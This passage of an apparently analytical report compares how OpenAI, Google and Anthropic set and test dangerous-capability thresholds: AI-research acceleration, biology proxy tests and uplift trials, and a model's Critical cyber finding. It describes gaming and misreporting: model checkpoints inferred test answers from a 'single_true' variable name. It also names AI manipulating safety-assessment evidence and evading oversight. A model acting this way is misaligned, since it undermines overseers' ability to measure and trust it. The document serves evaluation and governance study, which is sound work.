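| Anthropic, acceleration | Plausibly account for much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress | The pace without significant AI help |

OpenAI's High level is much easier to reach than the others, because a company can give every researcher an excellent assistant long before it can replace them. OpenAI intends High as an early milestone, by which the company should have made good progress on the safety and security work that Critical would require.

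Google's acceleration level has the opposite problem, because a model reaches it only after people have used the model and progress has sped up. By then, the company may already be training an even more capable model. OpenAI calls this type of sign a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research scientist. Anthropic deals with the delay by counting a doubling it expects as well as one it observes.

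Google argues that AI research capabilities are in one respect easier to assess than weapons capabilities. Outsiders might try harder than Google to get a model to help with weapons, so Google has to test conservatively. Nobody is likely to try harder than a frontier company to speed up AI research, so Google can treat its own progress as evidence of what a model can do. This is a good point, but it also means the best evidence is inside the company, where outsiders cannot easily check it.

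### What doubling the pace of progress means

Anthropic illustrates its acceleration threshold with a calculation. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power used to train models triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Training is then effectively 3 × 3 = 9 times as large as a year earlier. Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of progress in one. Because each year's growth multiplies the previous year's result, training would effectively become 9 × 9 = 81 times as large, not 18.

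Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily have this effect. Using the same figures, if doubled productivity also doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms would improve by 3 × 3 = 9 times in a year. (This assumption is generous, since researchers also need computing power for their experiments.) But better research does not immediately produce more chips, so computing power would still only triple, and the total improvement would be 27 times. That is a year and a half of progress at the normal rate of 9 times a year (9^1.5 = 27). To reach 81 times with computing power still tripling, algorithms would have to improve by 27 times, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

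OpenAI's Critical level requires a much larger speed-up. A fifth of the usual time means five times the pace, which on Anthropic's figures would be a factor of 9 to the power of 5, or about 59,000, in a year. OpenAI requires this pace for only several months, and gives the example of a step like the one from o1 to o3 taking four weeks. Even so, a company could meet Anthropic's acceleration threshold and still be far from OpenAI's, unless its model were already a superhuman research scientist.

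### Why Anthropic kept rewording its threshold

Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. That month, Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of RSP updates that ruling out this ability in new models had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of the RSP with a new threshold, and it has since changed the part of that threshold about acceleration twice.

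| Version | When a model or the pace of progress would meet the condition |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Progress is also twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace without significant AI contributions |

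Readers had pointed out that the February wording could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. As the calculation above shows, a company could double productivity and still be far from doubling the pace of progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress, and added the 81-times example and the separate test of whether models could replace its whole research staff.

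Anthropic presented the change as mainly a clarification, but the change also replaced the baseline. The old baseline was the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024, which is on record, although people measure it differently. The new baseline is how fast AI would progress today without help from AI, which Anthropic has to estimate because nobody can observe it.

The new baseline created the problem that version 3.4 addresses. Suppose that without AI, progress would have slowed from ninefold a year to threefold, perhaps because chips had become scarce, but AI research assistants kept it at ninefold. Progress would then be twice as fast as without AI, since two threefold gains make a ninefold gain. Under the April wording, Anthropic could have had to treat this as dramatic acceleration, even though the pace had not increased. The July wording adds a comparison with the fastest pace sustained over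 at least three generations of models without significant AI help. If that pace was ninefold a year, progress would now have to reach 81-fold a year to count as dramatic acceleration.

Anthropic does this because it wants to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the building of still better AI. If other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution, the trend may continue unchanged. For the same reason, Anthropic now requires that further acceleration seem likely, whereas in April it only had to be possible.

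This is reasonable for a threshold about speed, but automated research raises other concerns. Anthropic warns that at this stage AI systems might do much of the analysis behind its safety assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. In the example, AI contributes half of all progress, so that danger could be present even though the pace is steady. The test of replacing all researchers would also miss it if some of them were still essential. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned systems would probably catch it, so that row is more important than it looks.

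Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Three wordings in less than five months bear that out.

### One model under three frameworks

Suppose Halden now builds H5, and its staff establish three things about it:

- It gives a biology graduate significant help, well beyond what the tools of 2021 or the chatbots of 2023 could offer, in making and releasing a known pathogen that could kill thousands.
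- It finds unknown flaws in well-protected web browsers and writes working attacks on them without help. Halden has not tried it on other kinds of software.
- Halden's researchers get twice as much done with it as they did in 2024, but Halden's models are improving no faster than before.

| Ability | OpenAI's PF | Google's FSF | Anthropic's RSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known pathogen | High: yes. Critical: no | CCL: probably. If not, TCL: probably | Known weapons: probably. Novel weapons: no |
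| Browser flaws | High: yes. Critical: unclear | CCL: unclear | No threshold |
| Researchers' output | High: probably. Critical: no | Acceleration: no. Automation: no | Automated R&D: no |

The biology results agree fairly well. Google's result is uncertain because Google uses terms it doesn't define, and Anthropic's is uncertain because a pathogen that kills thousands may not be "catastrophic" as Anthropic uses the term.

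It is unclear whether a few browsers count as the "many" critical systems that the Critical threshold for cyber requires. Billions of people rely on browsers, and an attacker who breaks into one can often go further, so Halden could argue it either way, but it would do better to test H5 on other software. Under Google's wording, more tests might not be enough, since Halden would also have to estimate how much extra damage attackers could do with H5.

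H5 probably reaches OpenAI's High level for AI research, because it doubles a researcher's output, which is roughly what a first-rate assistant might achieve. Doubling output is not enough to reach any of Google's or Anthropic's AI research thresholds. If Halden's progress later jumped from 9-fold a year to 81-fold, H5 would almost certainly cross both companies' acceleration thresholds but would still fall short of the speed in OpenAI's Critical level.

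Nothing on the list shows whether H5 would reach the misalignment thresholds. For Google's, Halden would need to test how well H5 can evade oversight. For Anthropic's, Halden would also need to examine how it uses H5, because a model that does half of the researchers' work may already have the access and trust that the threshold describes.

### How exact a threshold should be

The main argument for exact thresholds is that outsiders can check them. A company with a finished model and impatient customers has an incentive to interpret a vague threshold in its own favor, and an exact one leaves less room for that. Exact thresholds also help staff prepare. If they know the threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, they can estimate when they will reach it and start the necessary security work beforehand.

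But precise thresholds can still be wrong or poorly supported. Anthropic's first policy automatically required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to replicate autonomously. A year later, Anthropic decided that this ability did not call for those safeguards and made it a checkpoint for further investigation instead. The first policy also required a sixfold safety margin in its tests, so that they would give warning before further scaling made a model dangerous. Anthropic then found that its methods could not predict such margins with any confidence.

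Anthropic has changed the response to a threshold more than the threshold itself. Under the 2025 version of its policy, a model that crossed certain thresholds needed the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). For future models, Anthropic no longer specifies lists of controls in advance, an approach it found "overly rigid". Instead, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that the danger is under control. For known biological weapons, the argument must show that using the company's products or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

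There is a good case for requiring a company to argue that its model is safe, rather than giving it a list of required protections. If the list requires a filter on dangerous biology questions and attackers find a way round the filter, the company still meets the list's requirements but can no longer honestly argue that the model is safe. An argument can also include protections that nobody had invented when the company wrote its policy.

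The weakness is that people may reasonably disagree about whether an argument is strong, whereas outsiders can often check whether a company has a particular control. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty and thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, probably under government regulation. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on its risk assessments.

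Google and OpenAI are moving in the same direction. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, to deploy a model that has reached a critical capability level (CCL). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes such arguments as an "aspirational north star" and says that AI developers will find it hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

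A company can specify a threshold without specifying the safeguards it will require, as OpenAI did with Critical. In 2025, it described in some detail what a Critical model could do but had not worked out the safeguards for one, so the PF required it to halt development until it had. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026, when Astra was close to that level or past it, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Since OpenAI could not foresee the right safeguards sixteen months ahead, Anthropic's doubts about fixed lists look justified. The published threshold was still useful, because it let outsiders understand what OpenAI was admitting about Astra and gave them a standard to hold the company to. Companies can therefore define thresholds exactly while leaving the safeguards open to argument. Anthropic's repeated attempts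 to define automated research precisely suggest that it also sees the value of exact thresholds.

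## Running the evaluations and scoring them

Like Halden, real companies often cannot test for a dangerous capability directly, so they run substitute tests and use the results to argue whether the model has reached the threshold. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the human scores, indicative thresholds and model results for each biology test. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cyber but treats it as High in biology.

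### From a threshold to a test

Evaluators first identify the bottleneck in the harmful task, the point at which most people who tried it would fail. OpenAI's High level concerns help for novices, and the company hypothesizes that laboratory skill is one of their main bottlenecks. This includes especially tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down, and troubleshooting, which is finding out why an experiment failed. The later steps depend on this hypothesis. If the real difficulty were obtaining materials, a model could do very well on troubleshooting questions without making an attack much more likely.

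The next step is to build or choose a proxy test, a safe task that needs the same skill. Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but they show the model the right answer among the options. OpenAI deals with this in two ways. It rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a dataset made by the research organisation FutureHouse, so that the model has to produce its own answer. In its virology test, each question has between four and ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every true one and no false ones. There are 15 possible answers with four statements and 1,023 with ten, so guessing rarely works.

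Experts then take the same test to provide a human baseline. For three of its four High tests, OpenAI sets the indicative threshold at the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. The groups of experts are small, and only 12 scientists took one of the tests. In a group of that size, two or three people score above the 80th percentile, so one unusually good participant could move the threshold by several points.

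The threshold concerns novices, but the evaluation compares the model with experts, on the reasoning that a novice whose model troubleshoots as well as a good virologist has something like a virologist on call. But the novice still has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately and carry out the advice by hand, and the questions test none of that.

### Elicitation and timing

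Good elicitation means using the model's highest settings and giving it suitable tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, run programs and check its work. It can also mean allowing several attempts. If Halden's H4 solves a problem on 30 percent of its tries, the chance that it succeeds at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent. The five-try figure is more relevant to a user who can recognise a right answer immediately, and so can keep asking until one appears, than to a user who needs three weeks in a laboratory to check each answer.

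OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests that approximate everything the attacker in its threat model could extract from the model. This means using the best scaffolding available and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If the company plans to release the weights, testers should also try fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), because anyone who downloaded the model could do the same. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since people may find better methods later.

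Google "seeks" to apply suitable scaffolding, extra computing power when the model answers and other aids, to test the kinds of system people are likely to build with the model. Its account of these tests doesn't mention a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, which is no longer in force, did call for testing without safety training that could hide a capability, on the assumption that outsiders might bypass that training or steal the model.

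The frameworks also have different rules on when to test:

| Framework | Main assessment | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's PF | Before every external release of a frontier model, and for internal agents that substantially advance the frontier | Again if capability rises unexpectedly, or if a new feature or the release of weights makes the old reports inapplicable |
| Google's FSF | Before the first external release of a new frontier model | A lighter check after post-training runs, and a full one if new capabilities could undermine the case for accepting the risk |
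| Anthropic's RSP | A Risk Report every three to six months | A published discussion of any significantly more capable model and how it changes the last report's analysis |

OpenAI's rule has a broad exception. The framework covers a deployment only if the model could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. Once OpenAI has High safeguards in place for biology, it only needs to determine whether the next model has reached Critical in that area. Google also makes an exception, for releases to a few trusted testers. These don't require a full assessment if Google would accept the risk even for a model that had reached a threshold.

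OpenAI now releases models so often that it divides its testing into two kinds. Every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with indicative thresholds. OpenAI adds "deep dives" where its safety advisers want further evidence. These may include laboratory studies, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, or tests by outside organisations. The biology tests in the Astra card are mostly scalable evaluations.

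### Astra's four tests for High

The table shows Astra's scores on the High tests, with questions the model declined to answer treated in three ways. OpenAI reports the raw score and the score with refusals counted as successes. The last column excludes refused questions. It is calculated from the other two scores, on the assumption that refusals earned no credit in the raw score.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Raw score | Refusals as successes | Refusals left out |
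|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% | 60.2% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% | 43.1% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% | 86.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% | 57.0% |

The virology questions come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. The 36 virologists it recruited averaged 22.1 percent, and one at the 78th percentile scored 30.8 percent. OpenAI rounded this up to 31 percent as an estimate of the 80th percentile. Astra scores well above 31 percent under any of the three methods.

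ProtocolQA is the only test on which Astra scores below the threshold, which OpenAI based on 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Each question describes a well-known published procedure with a serious mistake in it, along with the disappointing result, and the model has to explain how to fix it. Astra scored 45 percent and the threshold is 54 percent, but with 108 questions the margin of error is about nine points either way, which just reaches the threshold and makes the shortfall less certain. This margin doesn't include the uncertainty in the threshold itself, which is based on only 19 people.

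For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down 52 procedures that they had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online, then invented three realistic errors for each. Twelve other scientists provided the baseline. Astra's results on TroubleshootingBench and ProtocolQA suggest different conclusions, though both tests are about fixing laboratory procedures. One possible reason is that experts found TroubleshootingBench harder, since its threshold is 36.4 percent and ProtocolQA's is 54 percent.

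Correcting for refusals moves Astra from below the threshold to above it on the tacit knowledge test, which OpenAI built with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The threshold is 48 right answers out of 60, the score experts would get as a group if their most common answer to each question counted as the group's answer. Astra's raw score was 38, or 63.33 percent. It rises to 54 when OpenAI counts refusals and partial, cautious answers as successes.

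Nobody knows how Astra would have done on those 16 questions. Each has four options, so by guessing it would have got about four right, for a total of 42 (70 percent), which is below the threshold. If it had done as well as it did on the questions it answered, it would have got about 14 right, for a total of 52 (about 87 percent). The second assumption seems more likely, because models usually refuse questions for their subject, not their difficulty. But the most dangerous questions may also be the hardest, so the score could lie in between.

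Counting every refusal as a success is the cautious choice, since it can only overstate what the model knows. But the corrected score rises as a company trains its models to refuse more, and a model that refused every question would score 100 percent. Leaving out refused questions, as SecureBio does in its own tests of Astra, avoids this problem but can mislead if those questions are unusually hard or easy. The best solution is to test a helpful-only model, as the Preparedness Framework suggests. Astra withheld more than a quarter of its answers on the tacit knowledge test, so the version OpenAI tested there clearly didn't have a negligible refusal rate.

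Refusals also complicate comparisons over time. OpenAI found that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the High tests. It attributes most of the very large jumps in reported scores to safety training rather than greater ability. A reader who saw only the corrected scores might conclude that the model's knowledge of biology had improved greatly.

Three of the four corrected scores are above their thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI treats Astra as High. It did the same with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) notes that scores on the High tests had slipped slightly and those on the Critical tests had improved slightly.

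### Astra's four tests for Critical

Experts trying to develop a new threat face different bottlenecks, which OpenAI says include coming up with creative ideas and designing new pathogens. OpenAI tests design by giving the model data from real experiments and asking it to predict unseen results. The experiments involve no dangerous organisms, but predicting their results well requires some of the same understanding as designing a pathogen.

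| Test | What the model predicts | Threshold | Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 | Not reported |
| SHP2 protein function | How small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 cell entry | How well existing bat virus proteins work with the cells of various mammals | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
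| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Which mutations will appear next in a virus that infects bacteria, and in its host's DNA | 9.40 (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 |

The four scores are on different scales. The AAV score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts all the variants in the right order and about 0 if its order is no better than chance. The SHP2 score is the share of the variation in the results that the predictions explain. The coronavirus score combines several measures. The phage score penalises the model for giving a low probability to mutations that then occurred, so a lower score is better.

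OpenAI reports no human scores for any of these tests, so it had to set the thresholds by judgement. For AAV, it relied on guidance from experts inside and outside the company. For the three newer tests, it held rounds of internal discussion and surveyed 14 outside experts. For the phage test, it also had a statistical baseline, which predicted new mutations from those that appeared often in other runs of the experiment. OpenAI calls all the thresholds preliminary and says the three newer ones were "difficult" to set.

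These thresholds have a weaker basis than those for the High tests. Experts can take a troubleshooting test, so their performance can be measured. But the 14 people who were asked what score would show that a model could help design a new pathogen were judging something that nobody has observed. Readers should therefore pay more attention to how far the scores fall short than to the exact thresholds. Astra falls far short on the coronavirus and phage tests but comes closer on AAV. A simple baseline that uses a freely available protein model scores 0.288 on AAV, and Astra's score is about three quarters of the way from there to the 0.600 threshold. Astra did no better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529.

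The helpful-only version did slightly better than the ordinary one on two tests and worse on SHP2. If refusals had been lowering the ordinary version's scores by much, the helpful-only version should have been clearly ahead on all three. The small differences may be due to chance or to a side effect of the training that removes refusals. OpenAI uses the better of the two results, which is sensible when the purpose is to find the most a model can do.

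The four tests also leave a large part of the Critical threshold uncovered. None measures whether a model connected to laboratory equipment could make a biological threat by itself, which would also count as Critical. OpenAI began to examine this in its next system card. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how a company called Sequitur Research tested how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could do by itself with harmless organisms. OpenAI also added two tests related to scientific ideas. In one, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In the other, it invents new methods for making predictions in biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and novelty separately. OpenAI describes all three tests as exploratory.

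### How tests fail

Faults in an evaluation can make a model look more or less capable than it is. Underestimating capability is more dangerous, because a company may release the model without the safeguards it needs. Overestimating it also does harm, since staff who have seen several false alarms may stop taking the tests seriously.

Contamination is a common fault of the first kind. It occurs when a model's training data included the questions or their answers, so the model remembers them instead of working them out. The clearest case in the Astra card is a cyber test of 41 known flaws in a browser component, on which the model scored 100 percent even at the lowest level of reasoning that OpenAI tried. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in. OpenAI concluded that the scores might be inflated and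 built a second test from flaws made public after the model's training data ended.

In biology, OpenAI guards against contamination mainly by using unpublished data. It wrote the tacit knowledge questions in-house with Gryphon Scientific, and the three newer Critical tests use results from scientists who had not released them. Because SHP2 is a well-studied protein, OpenAI also gave the model the results for about half of the variants, including the well-known ones, and scored it only on the others.

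A test can also reveal information about its answers. OpenAI used to test whether a model could tell which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. The model wasn't told how many worked, but the number was always one. Staff reading the transcripts found that some versions of the model saved partway through training had inferred this from a variable name in the test software that included the words "single_true". If a model must name the exact set of working proteins, there are 31 possible answers when at least one works, but only five when exactly one does. With five possible answers, guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time, compared with a threshold of 30 percent.

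Astra scored zero on this test, compared with 7.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The zero is also strange, because picking one protein at random each time should have got about a fifth of the answers right. It probably reflects how the model approached the task, for example by choosing several proteins or none, more than what it knows about proteins. OpenAI has now retired the test. The test's two problems are a good argument for reading transcripts as well as scores, since neither would be visible from the threshold and total score alone.

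OpenAI retired another design test because of doubts about its answer key. The model had to design DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind to, and other software predicted how well each design would work. Nobody checked the designs in a laboratory, so a high score could mean that the model understood the biology or that it had learned to imitate the software's mistakes. The replacements use experimental results.

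Graders and questions can be faulty too. OpenAI found that the public grading program for one cyber test could not reliably trace the cause of a flaw, which capped scores. It also found that an older test of AI research included problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions. Such errors lower scores, so they can hide a dangerous capability.

Many tests eventually saturate, meaning scores come so close to the highest achievable that the test no longer distinguishes between models. OpenAI thinks this may have happened to the tacit knowledge test and may be happening to TroubleshootingBench. Astra's raw score on TroubleshootingBench is only 48 percent, but a test's practical ceiling can be well below 100 percent if some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the answer key, or if a model keeps refusing the same ones.

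A saturated test can still confirm that a new model is at least as capable as the old ones, but it can't detect further gains in capability. OpenAI said in September that it was considering retiring both tests. At the end of October, its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life sciences research model, still included TroubleshootingBench. Keeping an old test for a while lets the company compare models over time, but it needs a harder test to base the decision on.

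### Biology testing at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic uses a wider mix of methods. For Claude Opus 4.6, it combined automated tests, two human uplift trials, and red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. One group of red teamers came from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI.

Anthropic's conclusions resemble OpenAI's. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published two days before the Astra card, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the underlying model has the capabilities described in the threshold for known weapons but falls short of the threshold for novel weapons. It reached the same conclusion about novel weapons for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that judgement but doubted that tests of this kind would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

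Anthropic and OpenAI both use SecureBio's virology questions, which gives outsiders a rare chance to compare their models. *Section 2*, an online summary of test results for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, reports a score of 57.4 percent. Astra's raw score was 55.8 percent. The two models look about equal, but the companies may have used different tools and treated refusals differently. Astra's score ranges from 56 to 63 percent depending just on how refusals are treated.

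For design, Anthropic compares its model with people, which OpenAI's Critical tests do not do. On a test of predicting what a biological sequence does, Mythos Preview scored higher on average than 75 percent of a group representing the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology, but it did not consistently match the best 10 percent. This comparison makes the score much easier to interpret than 0.40 on a scale with no human results. However, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns much rarer specialists than the people in this group.

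In Google's framework, by contrast, the alert threshold for a Critical Capability Level can draw on test results, expert assessments and other information. It need not be a score, and the framework gives no figures for it. This lets Google consider evidence that a fixed test would miss, but outsiders have no figure like OpenAI's 31 percent in virology to compare a result with.

### Human uplift trials

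An uplift trial, like the one Halden ran with biology students, measures what people can do with a model's help. This is closer to what the thresholds for known weapons describe than the results of proxy tests, which measure what the model can do alone. If the organisers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and the groups are large enough, chance differences in skill should roughly cancel out, and the remaining gap between the groups is the model's effect.

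Human uplift trials are expensive and were once very rare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that only Anthropic, out of seven developers, had reported one. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. With so few people in each group, one or two strong participants could have noticeably changed the result.

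Anthropic later ran a virology trial with Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people using the model as an agent that could carry out many steps by itself. Plans made with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, versus 6.6 with Opus 4.6. The model clearly helped people write better plans, but if a critical failure is an error that would stop the work, the average plan would still have failed.

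A trial that only assesses written plans also cannot show whether people could carry them out. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. About half could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Among those with AI, 5.2 percent completed a core set of harmless biology tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

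This result casts some doubt on the proxy tests. Models of that period already did better than most virologists on written troubleshooting questions. If that skill translated directly into help for novices, the group with AI should have done much better. The likely explanation is that the novices met problems the questions leave out, such as clumsy technique, not noticing a mistake, or not knowing what to ask.

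But the trial doesn't show that the models were useless. Only four or five people in each group finished, so a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. Some individual tasks showed signs of a benefit. For example, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, though this difference could be due to chance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6 (a large benefit).

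The models have also improved since mid-2025, and people have become better at using them, so it would be a mistake to read a result about those earlier models as evidence that Astra is safe. OpenAI treats Astra as High based on the proxy tests, but says further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion".

The trial suggests that low scores on the proxy tests in a system card are more informative than high ones. If troubleshooting is a bottleneck, a model that does badly on a troubleshooting test despite good elicitation probably can't give a novice much help in the laboratory. A model that does well might help a great deal or hardly at all. Treating a high score as a reason for safeguards is still reasonable, because unnecessary safeguards do far less harm than a weapon that safeguards could have prevented.

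Companies can't run a laboratory trial for every model. Hong and colleagues ran theirs in the summer of 2025 and published it the following February, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. It would be more practical to use such trials to calibrate the written questions. If researchers tested several models with both, they could find out which scores predict that novices will succeed in the laboratory, and set the indicative thresholds at those scores instead of at the 80th percentile of a dozen experts.

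## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

After the tests, someone has to decide whether the scores show that the model has crossed a threshold. Suppose that before testing H4, Halden's staff thought there was a 30 percent chance that it could give a biology graduate significant help with a known pathogen. They expect a model with that ability to pass their virology test 95 percent of the time. But because the test covers only part of the task, they expect a model without the ability to pass 60 percent of the time.

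If H4 passes, the probability that it has the ability rises from 30 percent to (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 40 percent. If it fails, the probability drops to about 5 percent, which nearly rules the ability out. The figures are invented, but a pass is weaker evidence than a fail in a similar way whenever a test measures a skill that is necessary but not sufficient for the harmful task.

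A pass would be stronger evidence if Halden could test the harmful task itself. Perhaps only 1 percent of models without the ability would pass such a test, in which case a pass would raise the probability that the model has the ability to about 98 percent. Nobody can run such a test for biological weapons. A company can get close for cyberattacks by letting the model attack real software in a closed laboratory, which is probably why OpenAI has been firmer about cyber than about biology.

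### Three kinds of verdict

"Crossed" means the company believes the model has the ability the threshold describes. "Cannot be ruled out" means the evidence leaves that question open. "Treated as crossed" means the company has decided to apply the safeguards anyway, even if nobody ever settles the question.

OpenAI used all three in 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes "treating" its models as High in two categories. OpenAI then could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, and later decided that Astra was. The November ratings below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

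| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Treated as High | Treated as High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Treated as High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | High | Critical | High |

Companies don't always distinguish between these verdicts. In the biology section of the Astra card, OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution, but in its summary of the findings it writes that Astra "reaches" High. In June, Anthropic said it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, its label for the threshold on known weapons, and it later judged that Mythos 5.1 does have them. The stronger wording doesn't necessarily reflect stronger evidence.

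Some thresholds are worded so that serious doubt about whether a model has a capability is enough for it to cross. Google's threshold for stealth uses "cannot rule out", and Anthropic's for acceleration uses "plausibly". Google can also report that a model has reached an alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level above it, as it did in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyberattack capability.

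A company that treats a threshold as crossed puts safeguards in place without waiting for proof, which is sensible when proof would take a year of laboratory trials. But the company then has less reason to find out how capable the model is. A model that barely helps a novice gets the same label as one that helps enormously.

### GPT-6 Astra and Critical cyber capability

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day and paused internal work with the model unless that work met stricter security requirements. On 1 September, with more evidence, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released Astra two days later.

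Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that this test of known browser flaws was contaminated, so the score is weak evidence of Astra's ability. The replacement test uses 20 more recent flaws, all serious, in V8, a widely used engine for running JavaScript. On this test, Astra took control of the target much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote far less text. It also found and used two flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, a result that contamination can't explain.

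The strongest evidence comes from attacks on real software. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel (its core), along with common research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of the model as assistants. Human experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also attacked the kernel, going from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

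Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, also tried Astra on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI has two alternative conditions for Critical, and its public description of the finding follows the first, which concerns zero-days. The evidence fits some parts of that condition better than others.

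| Part of the condition | Evidence that Astra meets it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Finds and exploits zero-days | Did so in OpenAI's tests and in Irregular's | Very little |
| "Of all severity levels" | Several of the flaws were severe | OpenAI gives no breakdown by severity |
| "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | A released browser and a hardened kernel | Two targets are few, and Irregular saw no success on fully hardened ones |
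| "Without human intervention" | Experts gave no technical help | Experts noticed the missing browser protections and sent Astra back |

The doubt about human intervention is minor because checking whether an attack works on the real product takes much less skill than devising one. An attacker would soon find out by trying it.

The terms "many" and "hardened" are harder to apply. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened." Astra may also have done better at OpenAI because it had more help there, since Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. If so, Irregular's negative result reflects the test conditions more than the model's limits.

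Extrapolating from two targets to "many" seems reasonable. Browsers and kernels are among the most heavily defended software, so a model that breaks into one of each within two days can probably break into many other systems. However, Astra had the source code, which attackers often lack. OpenAI has some evidence on how Astra performs without it. On a test of 262 compiled programs without source code, Astra fully solved 99.2 percent with four attempts at each, compared with 68.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But those programs were written for the test and are not hardened critical systems.

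The evidence is weaker for the other way of reaching Critical, which is to carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish. On Irregular's test of long attacks, Astra solved nine of ten scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59 percent of attempts. These results show persistence and planning, but OpenAI does not show that the strategies were new.

A strict reader could have stopped at "cannot be ruled out". OpenAI was right to go further, because it had watched the model do something very close to what the threshold describes. Waiting for the model to break a dozen more systems would have added little evidence.

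### AI research

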